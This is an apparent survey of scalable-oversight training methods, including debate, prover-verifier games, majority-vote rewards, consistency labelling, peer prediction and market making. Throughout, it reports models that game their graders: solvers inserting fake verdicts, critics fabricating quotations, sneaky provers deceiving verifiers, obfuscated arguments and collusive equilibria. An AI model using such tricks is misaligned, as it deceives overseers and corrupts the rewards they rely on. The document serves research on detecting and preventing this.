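A grader may be unable to tell whether a critique is right. Somebody could criticise the critique, but that criticism might be wrong too. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed letting this continue until the disagreement comes down to something the grader can settle. Their training scheme works as follows:

1. Two copies of a model receive a question, and each states an answer.
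2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A judge, who may be much less capable than the debaters, decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

The debates are only needed during training. Afterwards, users can ask the model a question and take its opening answer.

Honesty should win because a debater that gives a false answer faces an equally capable opponent that earns a reward for exposing the error, while a true answer has no such error to expose. False answers should therefore lose more often, and training should make them rarer. This argument assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and regard its truth in any particular setting as an empirical question. The argument also requires that the judge can decide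 the last disputed point correctly, and that training settles on the honest strategy instead of cycling between tricks.

One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how a single disputed step can settle a long claim. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose one debater, the claimant, says there are 173. The judge doesn't want to test a thousand numbers, so the rules make the claimant split the total into a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 173, so at least one is wrong. The challenger picks a wrong half, the claimant splits that half, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

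| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Claimant's number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,023 | 172 | 173 |
| 512 to 1,023 | 75 | 76 |
| 768 to 1,023 | 37 | 38 |
| 896 to 1,023 | 18 | 19 |
| … | … | … |
| 1,003 only | 0 | 1 |

After ten splits, the dispute is about whether 1,003 is prime. It is 17 × 59, so the claimant loses. The judge has checked ten additions and one number. A range of about a million would take only 20 splits.

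Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory. A judge who checks answers directly can handle problems in NP. If the debaters play perfectly, debate lets the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns. They present this as an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly and human judges make mistakes. In their one experiment, a classifier identified handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters competed to choose the pixels.

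### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting example, the challenger has to know at every split which half of the range has the wrong count. The original theory allowed the honest side unlimited computing power to work this out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more computing power. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form a person could check, so they can't save work by examining only the disputed part.

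If debaters divide up the argument, a dishonest one can divide it so that nobody can find the flaw. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Barnes reported in 2020 that it had arisen unplanned in experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time.

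A dishonest claimant says that the number is prime. To support this, it divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Both debaters can tell from the quick test that there is a false claim, but neither can tell which one it is. The challenger has to guess, with a one-in-ten chance of picking the right interval. If the claimant splits each chosen interval into ten more, the chance of guessing correctly in all three rounds is one in a thousand. The judge will almost always end up checking a true statement and awarding the win to the dishonest claimant.

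In prover–estimator debate, the prover still divides its argument into smaller claims, but its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. It gains if it is right and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to how far off the estimate is. The debate continues on that claim, and a human judges the last one.

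In the factoring example, the estimator can give the number almost no chance of being prime and give each interval a 90% chance of containing no factor. These estimates are consistent, because exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor. Suppose the prover picks an interval and says that 90% is too low. The prover gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the interval has no factor, and loses 0.9 the one time in ten that it does. The average gain is zero, so the prover no longer benefits from hiding the flaw. If the estimator gave low probabilities to claims that the prover could show to be true, the prover would gain by picking one of them.

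Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold its own using an amount of computation comparable to the prover's. An honest prover is only sure to win under two conditions:

- **Provability:** the prover can answer correctly every smaller claim that the debate might reach.
- **Stability:** small doubts about the smaller claims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion.

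A stability number, ρ, measures how much the doubts can grow. If each smaller claim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If an argument has 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could leave the conclusion worthless.

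The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, which is inconvenient but safe. This could exclude a lot of mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of claims at each split. The factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so each split has to be small. The main theorem in an early version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 revision corrects it.

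The theorems describe what happens if both sides play well, but training might not teach them to. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to play the prover and the estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The prover hardly changed during training, and it often produced smaller claims that had little to do with the original one. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%. Guan and Hou attribute these results to a mismatch between the incentives and the way models learn, but models this small may be unable to do the task. They didn't test deliberately obfuscated arguments.

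### Debates between finished models

Most experiments have used debate to help a judge without training the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models read a story that the judge couldn't see and argued for different answers to a question about it. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%. But part of the benefit came from debaters quoting passages the judge hadn't read, and debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text.

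*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Google DeepMind, 2024) extended the tests to maths, coding and logic, where the judge has the same information as the debaters but is less capable. The results there were weaker and more mixed. This matters for training, where the usual problem is that the grader can read the whole answer and still can't tell whether it is right.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps in that situation. A strong model answered a coding problem or a visual logic puzzle, and another copy of the model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer and nobody replies. The table shows the change in the judge's macro-F1, which averages how well it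 identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

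The Qwen3.5-122B result depends on the prompt, and a simpler prompt gave 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, the judge improved in the way most useful for training, accepting wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejecting right ones about as often as before.

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge has to check the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings out of five, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked the work less often once it had a critique, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of resolving it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions with little effort before training. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the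 benefit.

### Training models by debate

Debate can help a judge before the debaters are trained and still fail in training, because the debaters will learn whatever wins. Early attempts to train debaters didn't make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success, on reading questions with two possible answers. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, and half the time it was wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

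Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both the solver and the critic. The solver wrote a solution to a competition-style maths problem, and the critic argued that it was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training, gave eight verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. If six favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that trained on them.

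| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers, a small gain of two percentage points. The difference later in training matters more. Accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic, but with the judge alone it fell even as the reward kept rising. A developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there, so a method that holds its accuracy is much safer to use.

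Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that looked like the judge's verdict. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic did not develop these tricks, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem faulty. When there was no critic, asking the judge to compare two solutions led to reward hacking even sooner than asking it to judge one.

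The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. The judge favoured length, so in early runs the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. The researchers prevented this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, which leaves little room to explain a subtle error. They also instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it only when the solver lost, so it learned to attack nearly everything. When they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the critic fabricated quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply recovered most of the accuracy lost with the weaker judge.

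Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment in which the solver became more accurate even though the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious criticisms. This may be possible because a critic that is equally persuasive against every solution lowers the rewards for all solutions to a problem together, which does no more harm than a uniformly harsh grader.

It isn't clear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated debate training in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). A model wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair. The researchers then favoured the solutions that won most often, as training would. On coding problems, doing this without a critic made the chosen solutions less accurate, and adding a critic reversed the effect. Favouring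 the most successful critiques as well made almost no further difference.

In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. Both findings could be right. Arcadia Alignment's method only selects among solutions that a finished model already writes, and its main tests covered just 28 questions. Reinforcement learning can teach the solver new tricks over many updates that a fixed critic might miss. Both experiments also used problems with definite answers. Nobody has shown that debate training works as well on essays, plans or research proposals, where persuasive language is harder to separate from good reasoning.

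### Training a verifier against a deceptive prover

In all these experiments the judge stays fixed while the debaters learn to influence it. Prover–verifier games train the judge too. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a large model, the prover, to solve primary-school maths problems and a smaller one, the verifier, to estimate whether each solution was correct. A prompt told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. It had to write solutions that the verifier accepted, correct ones when helpful and incorrect ones when sneaky.

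Each round began by training the verifier on solutions from earlier provers, using the known answers as labels. The researchers then trained the prover against the updated verifier. Any answer that suited the prover's role had to earn more than any that didn't, and among suitable answers, more convincing ones had to earn more. They tried several reward formulas. A simple one with these properties is 1 plus the verifier's score for a suitable answer, and 0 otherwise:

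| Prover's role | Final answer | Verifier's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Right | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Helpful | Right | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Helpful | Wrong | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sneaky | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Sneaky | Right | 0.9 | 0 |

The sneaky prover gives the verifier the mistakes it is most likely to miss, and the next round trains the verifier to catch them. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, even with kinds of attack absent from its training. The helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the method also produces a model that is good at deceiving people.

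Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to give correct answers. It was more accurate than the helpful prover, but people found its solutions hard to check. The researchers call the accuracy lost in exchange for clearer solutions a "legibility tax". Their method still needs known answers to train both the prover and the verifier. A developer could use it to train a verifier on problems with known answers and then have the verifier grade problems without them, but the researchers left training without a full set of answers to future work.

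## Can answers be graded by agreement, later outcomes or markets?

Critics and debaters help a judge reach a verdict, but the judge must still be able to settle the last disputed point. Some methods instead base the reward on the policy's other answers to the same question, other models' answers, later events that settle the question, or forecasts of how it will be settled.

### Rewarding the commonest answer

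A language model that attempts a maths problem many times tends to scatter its mistakes, while its correct attempts all arrive at the same number. The commonest answer is therefore right more often than a typical single attempt. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used this as a reward. They call the method test-time reinforcement learning because the policy trains on the questions of the test itself, without the answers. It works as follows:

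1. The policy writes 64 answers to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the commonest one.
3. The program keeps 32 of the 64 for training. Each gets a reward of 1 if it matches the commonest answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO updates the policy, and the updated policy supplies the next vote.

The table gives percentage accuracy before and after training. AIME is a competition for strong American school students. The average covers three maths tests and GPQA-Diamond, the set of hard science questions.

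| Model | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 31.1 → 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.4 → 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 26.8 → 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 53.8 → 64.5 |

Most of the improvement was in maths. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse, falling from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Training raised accuracy beyond that of the original model's majority vote, because the votes came from the policy and improved along with it. On one maths test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's single answers ended up more than 20 points more accurate than its majority vote had been at the start. On another, the 7-billion-parameter model did nearly as well as when it trained on the true answers to the same questions.

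Most rewards can be correct even when the votes are usually wrong. On AIME, the first votes picked the right answer only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When a vote picks a wrong answer, wrong answers that differ from it still correctly get 0. The high share of correct rewards makes the method look safer than it is. Suppose that out of 16 answers, three agree on a wrong number, one is right, and the other 12 are all different and wrong. The 12 zeros are correct, so 75% of the rewards are. But only the three answers that share the mistake get a positive advantage (+2.08), and the right answer gets −0.48, the same as the 12 scattered errors. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when a model's own votes can nevertheless replace an answer key.

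### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a question has two possible answers, the policy gives the right one 40% of the time, and each update uses a majority vote over three samples. The wrong answer wins the vote 65% of the time. When it wins by two to one, each wrong sample gets a reward of 1 and the right one gets 0, so GRPO gives each wrong sample an advantage of +0.71 and the right one −1.41.

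Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the average effect. If *p* is the probability of the right answer, an update changes its log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), in proportion to:

push = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (2*p* − 1)

This is the formula for a simpler algorithm. For three samples, GRPO's push is about 1.4 times as large but has the same shape.

| Probability of the right answer | Chance that the vote is right | Push |
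|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | +0.048 |
| 40% | 35% | −0.048 |
| 30% | 22% | −0.084 |
| 20% | 10% | −0.096 |
| 10% | 3% | −0.072 |
| 5% | 1% | −0.043 |

If the policy initially answers a question correctly 60% of the time, training moves it towards always giving the right answer. At 40%, it moves towards always giving the wrong one. This push gets stronger as the wrong answer becomes more common, and fades only when nearly every vote is unanimous. By then the policy rarely produces the right answer, so there are few correct responses left to reinforce.

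Taking more samples makes this worse. With 65 samples instead of three, the wrong answer would win the majority vote about 95% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, a larger sample identifies the policy's most likely answer more reliably but doesn't correct that answer if it is wrong. The paper adds that a developer generally can't detect this without outside supervision, because a confident mistake produces the same lopsided votes as a confident correct answer.

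When two answers start almost level, chance decides which one wins. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) give a simulated example in which the answer that started second won 30% of the runs. They also trained three models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the sets they trained on for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions. These models answered with a single token, so a model that reasons at length might not settle on one answer so firmly.

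Another danger of training on many questions at once is that the policy starts giving the same answer to all of them, which produces perfect agreement and full reward. Ding cites an earlier study in which training on up to 128 problems was stable but training on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. Ding attributes this to the questions sharing the model's parameters. Only a small share of the updates strengthens the model's preference on any one question, while updates from all the questions strengthen a tendency that affects every answer, such as a bias towards a particular number. With more questions, the model takes longer to settle on an answer to each one, so the shared tendency has more time to grow. In a small Transformer (the type of network behind language models), removing the shared component prevented the collapse to one answer, and restoring it brought the collapse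 back. The theory ranked training runs by risk fairly well but underestimated how often they would collapse.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found majority voting much less dependable than Zuo and colleagues did. With 1,024 training problems, it helped only models that already specialised in maths. A 3-billion-parameter general model improved at science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Zuo and colleagues trained on no more than 500 questions at a time, which may be one reason for the difference. Rahman and colleagues got majority voting to work on a small Llama model by training the model beforehand on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked reasoning.

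Rising agreement is therefore a poor sign of progress. In an experiment in *From the Inside Out* (2026), the winning answer's share of the vote rose much faster than in training on true answers, but accuracy was no better. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes TTRL-Guard, a safeguard that is meant to intervene before a wrong majority becomes entrenched but still relies on the policy's own answers. Checking answers with outside tools, as in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is more promising because a popular mistake can then lose the vote.

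### Labels that fit together

Voting compares several answers to one question. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that Anthropic researchers and others introduced, instead looks for consistency across judgements about many different questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a set of unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B". They search for the set of true and false labels with the highest score:

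score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

The program calculates mutual predictability by hiding one label, showing the model all the others and taking the logarithm of the probability the model gives the hidden label. It repeats this for every label and adds up the results. The constant α, usually between 20 and 50, sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

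For example, there might be four claims to label. One is that honesty is more harmless than lying, another is that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the other two are the reverse of these. If the labels favour honesty and correct code, the model might predict each label with 90% probability, and the log probabilities add up to 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. If the labels favour honesty and cheating, the model can't find a pattern, and at 50% each the total is −2.77. Labels that favour lying and cheating would also be consistent, but they fit the model's idea of "harmless" less well.

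Trying every combination is impossible for thousands of claims, so ICM builds up the set gradually:

1. It gives random labels to about eight claims.
2. It picks another claim, or one it has already labelled, and chooses the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, such as A being better than B and B better than A, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the best.
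4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on. This helps the search escape from a mediocre set of labels.

The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the labels. The table compares its accuracy with that of models trained on other labels.

| Task | Known answers or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
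|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% (known) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true? | 92.0% (known) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% (known) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

People scored only about 60% on the last task, so ICM drew out an ability that human labels could not have taught the model. Contradiction checks mattered most for comparing responses, where without them the search nearly always gave every claim the same label.

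Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 comparisons and trained a reward model on them. They trained one assistant, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, against this reward model and another against a reward model built from Anthropic's human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, though the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, not from people, so they are good evidence that ICM can reproduce what such a grader rewards but weaker evidence that users would like the assistant.

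ICM can only find a concept that the model already has and that stands out in the data. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. It is more worrying when the wrong concept stands out. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a method related to ICM that needs less compute, along with several other methods that need no labels. Given comments by politicians and others, most methods sorted them by political leaning even when the prompt asked which were true. On maths problems, they did worse when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. Combining methods helped only partly.

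*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes that ICM, repeated self-labelling and debate are ways of finding the set of behaviours that is most probable, taken as a whole, under a pretrained model. If so, their success depends on how well the model's probabilities match the truth, and they could favour a widespread human misconception that is perfectly coherent.

### Peer prediction

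Rewarding agreement also gives people a reason to hide unusual observations, a problem economists have studied in product reviews. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) propose paying reviewers according to how well their reports predict another reviewer's report, a scheme they call peer prediction.

In one example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A buyer has a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. Someone who has a bad experience should conclude that the product is probably bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. If reviewers are paid for matching the next review, this person can expect to earn more by falsely reporting a good experience.

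Under peer prediction, a central system converts each report into a forecast of the next one. A report of a bad experience becomes a 54% forecast that the next will be good, and a report of a good experience becomes a 71% forecast. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever the next reviewer reports. Scores are always negative, and closer to zero is better. For the buyer who had a bad experience, the expected scores are:

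| Report | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (true) | 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 | −0.69 |
| Good (false) | 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 | −0.75 |

The true report scores higher because it produces the more accurate forecast. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) removes the bias towards consensus in another way, by giving high scores to answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% of people give an answer that the group expected only 15% to give, it scores well despite being a minority view.

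In peer prediction, honesty gives a reviewer the best expected score only if the other reviewers are honest too. If everyone always reports a good experience, each reviewer scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, every time, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. A reviewer who reported a bad experience instead would score ln 0.54, or −0.62. Always reporting a good experience is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no reviewer gains by changing strategy alone. Reviewers score higher in this equilibrium than by all being honest, but their reports provide no information.

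Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another's:

score = ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before reading)

If the expert gives model B's answer a probability of 0.2 before reading model A's answer and 0.5 afterwards, A scores ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. An evasive answer that leaves the probability at 0.2 scores 0. The score measures how much A's answer helps the expert predict B's, so the expert doesn't have to judge whether A is right.

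The researchers took an 8-billion-parameter model that malicious fine-tuning had made less truthful and trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters and no special training. It also worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. In separate tests, direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger.

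Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models and experts share the same background beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium scores higher. The subtraction in the formula helps because an answer the expert could already have predicted scores zero. But this works only if the expert learns what the other models are doing. In the product example, an expert that kept using the original probabilities would give reviewers who always say "good" 0.09 per report and honest ones an average of only 0.015. If everyone swaps "good" and "bad" and the expert learns the code, that is also an equilibrium, and it scores the same as honesty. The training experiment couldn't show whether models would find such arrangements, because the researchers collected all the answers in advance and the policy couldn't adapt to the score.

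### Waiting for the outcome

A policy can't collude with real outcomes as it might with other models. If it forecasts an event, a developer can wait and score the forecast against what happened. If it proposes an experiment, the developer can run it. Training on unit tests already works this way, and the results arrive in seconds.

A common reward for a forecast is 1 minus the squared error, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and the policy writes two forecasts:

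| Outcome | Reward for forecasting 70% | Reward for forecasting 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The accurate forecast scores worse than the overconfident one 70% of the time, but it still scores higher on average because it loses by only 0.08 and wins by 0.32. In a group of two, GRPO's usual formula discards the size of these differences, because dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference into advantages of +1 and −1. The overconfident forecast then gets +1 seven times out of ten, so training favours it. Leaving out the division avoids this problem.

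Noise makes experiments expensive as well. Suppose one research idea is one percentage point better than another, and results vary between runs of the same experiment with a standard deviation of one point. With a single run of each, the better idea scores higher 76% of the time, and raising that to 98% takes eight runs of each. Even at one hour of computing per idea and $2 an hour, testing the 1.6 million answers of the training run described earlier would cost $3.2 million with one run each and about $26 million with eight.

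Delay is harder to avoid. Developers can train on past events, as long as these occurred after the model's training data ends and no search tool reveals the result. This supplies plenty of short-term questions, but it can't grade a prediction about whether a new policy or treatment will work in ten years.

Miller and colleagues designed peer prediction for cases where outcomes can't reliably be used to grade reports. The outcome may take too long to arrive. There may be no objective outcome, as with the quality of a film, or only one person may know it, as when a product breaks down and only its owner knows. The person making the report may also influence the outcome. For example, a member of an admissions committee who predicts that a student will be rejected can veto the student to make the prediction come true. Similarly, an AI agent that predicts the failure of a project it is working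 on could cause that failure.

### Market making

In a market, a good idea can earn money before its results are in, because an investor who expects an invention to succeed will pay for a share of it today. AI safety via market making, which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, applies a similar principle to training. One model, the predictor, forecasts what a person will conclude about a question after hearing all the arguments. Another model, the adversary, earns a reward for making an argument that changes the forecast.

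Suppose a person is asked whether a filter will make a well's water safe to drink, and the forecast is the probability that their final answer will be yes.

| Stage | Forecast | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 60% | – |
| Round 1: a test shows that the filter removes 99% of bacteria | 80% | 20 points |
| Round 2: the well contains arsenic, which the filter doesn't remove | 15% | 65 points |

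The person reads both arguments and puts the probability that the water will be safe at 10%. Training then moves all three forecasts towards 10% and corrects the 80% forecast most. The predictor learns that a reassuring test for bacteria may be followed by news about something else. If it starts the next such question at 20%, the bacteria test will hardly move it, and the adversary will get almost no reward for citing the test. When no argument can move the forecast, the predictor's first answer is what the person would conclude after hearing everything.

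Unlike debate, market making has a single adversary, which argues for whichever side would change the forecast most. Early in training, it can score higher by misleading. The adversary earned 85 points by raising the forecast before lowering it, but would have earned 45 by mentioning the arsenic straight away. This advantage disappears once the predictor's forecasts allow for the correction. A more lasting problem is that the training depends on the person's final judgement. If a false argument is convincing and nobody can produce a rebuttal that the person understands, the predictor will learn to forecast the mistake. Where a real outcome eventually becomes available, the developer can train the predictor on that instead.

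### Lessons from human institutions

In 2026 Hubinger compared four ways people discover things nobody knew before and matched each with a way of training AI.

| Human practice | Equivalent in training | Hubinger's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Testing ideas against real problems and experiments | Rewards based on outcomes | Clearly important, but some fields progress without new experiments, and people who only want results may keep them secret |
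| Peer review | Training against a grader, including debate | Works where checking is easy, as in maths; elsewhere it can reward papers that merely look good |
| Working on a problem in good faith and sharing what one finds | Letting a model think for a long time, then training it on what it worked out | Responsible for much of science, but hard to turn into a training procedure |
| Markets | Training forecasters, then rewarding ideas that change their forecasts | Very successful for people and little explored for AI |

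Hubinger's evidence against peer review is the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed when other scientists repeated the studies. Scientists who responded went further and described colleagues who became less honest the longer they worked under pressure to publish. On this view, science works because it attracts honest people, not because it rewards honesty, so copying its incentives probably wouldn't make a model honest. Another objection was that philosophy has no outcomes to test, so a market would have nothing to forecast. Philosophical work would then depend on the model's good faith, which requires a model that is already trustworthy and good at philosophy.

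A researcher who designs markets for AI mathematicians replied that peer review and markets are closely related and share a weakness. If the rewards depend only on what the models tell each other, the models can settle on any consistent code, as in the example where "good" and "bad" swap meanings. The researcher suggested anchoring the system with a small, steady supply of claims that somebody can test.

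The product example gives an idea of how few verified reports might be enough. When everyone else says "good", a reviewer who has had a bad experience gains 0.28 points by saying "good" too. If the system can verify one report in 20, a fine of more than 5.7 points for a false one would make honesty the better choice. With a larger fine, the system could check fewer reports. This only works if reviewers can't tell which reports it will check, and a model might well learn to distinguish claims that people can test from claims that they can't. The researcher had not yet tested the idea.

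### Testing the rules in simulation

Markets and debates can be run under many different rules, and training large language models under each set would be very expensive. In July 2026, researchers proposed a cheaper approach called synthetic scalable oversight, which replaces the real problem with an abstract network and trains tiny models to act inside it. Because the researchers generate the network themselves, they know every right answer, even when the problem is far too large for a person to check.

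So far they have tried this on mathematics. Each statement in the network is true or false, and links show how much proving one statement would help with proving another. The models can't see the whole network. At each step they can try to prove a statement, propose a new one, estimate whether one is true, publish their findings or send signals about other models' work. The aim is to prove or disprove a set of target statements quickly. The models have fewer than 10,000 parameters in total, so dozens of training runs take minutes on eight processors.

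The researchers wrote three sets of rules by hand: a reward for the whole team whenever anyone settles a target, a prediction market, and a bounty for proving anything. A search program then tried about 4,000 other reward rules, each represented by a small neural network. The best one settled targets more efficiently than all three handwritten sets, but the researchers can't yet explain how it works.

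The results depend heavily on how realistic the network is. A bounty for proving anything looks competitive if the network contains only theorems worth proving, so the researchers had to include useless ones. Existing libraries of formal mathematics are a poor guide to how many to include, because they leave out trivial results and duplicate proofs. The researchers have also sketched networks for debates and experimental research, but have not reported training in them. They regard connecting the tiny models to real language models as the ultimate test of whether the simulation is accurate, and they have not done this either.

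## What happens when a model is trained hard against a grader?

Training against an imperfect grader usually helps at first. Later, the grader's score may keep rising while the policy's work gets worse as measured by a more trusted gold standard. Researchers call this stage overoptimisation. It happened to the solver in the Google DeepMind debate experiment when it had no critic, and to the policy that GPT-4o-mini graded with medical rubrics. A grader is most accurate on answers like those in its training data, but training moves the policy away from such answers and towards whatever scores well, including anything the grader rewards by mistake.

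### The curves from 2022

Researchers had often seen this effect but had not measured it carefully, because collecting human judgements at every stage of training would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This gold-standard model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a small reward model and used the large one to check whether the answers were really improving.

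They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the grader picks its favourite, without any training. To measure how far each method moved from the original policy, they used *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9 and a *d* of about 2.4. Two formulas fitted the gold-standard scores well:

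best-of-n: gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

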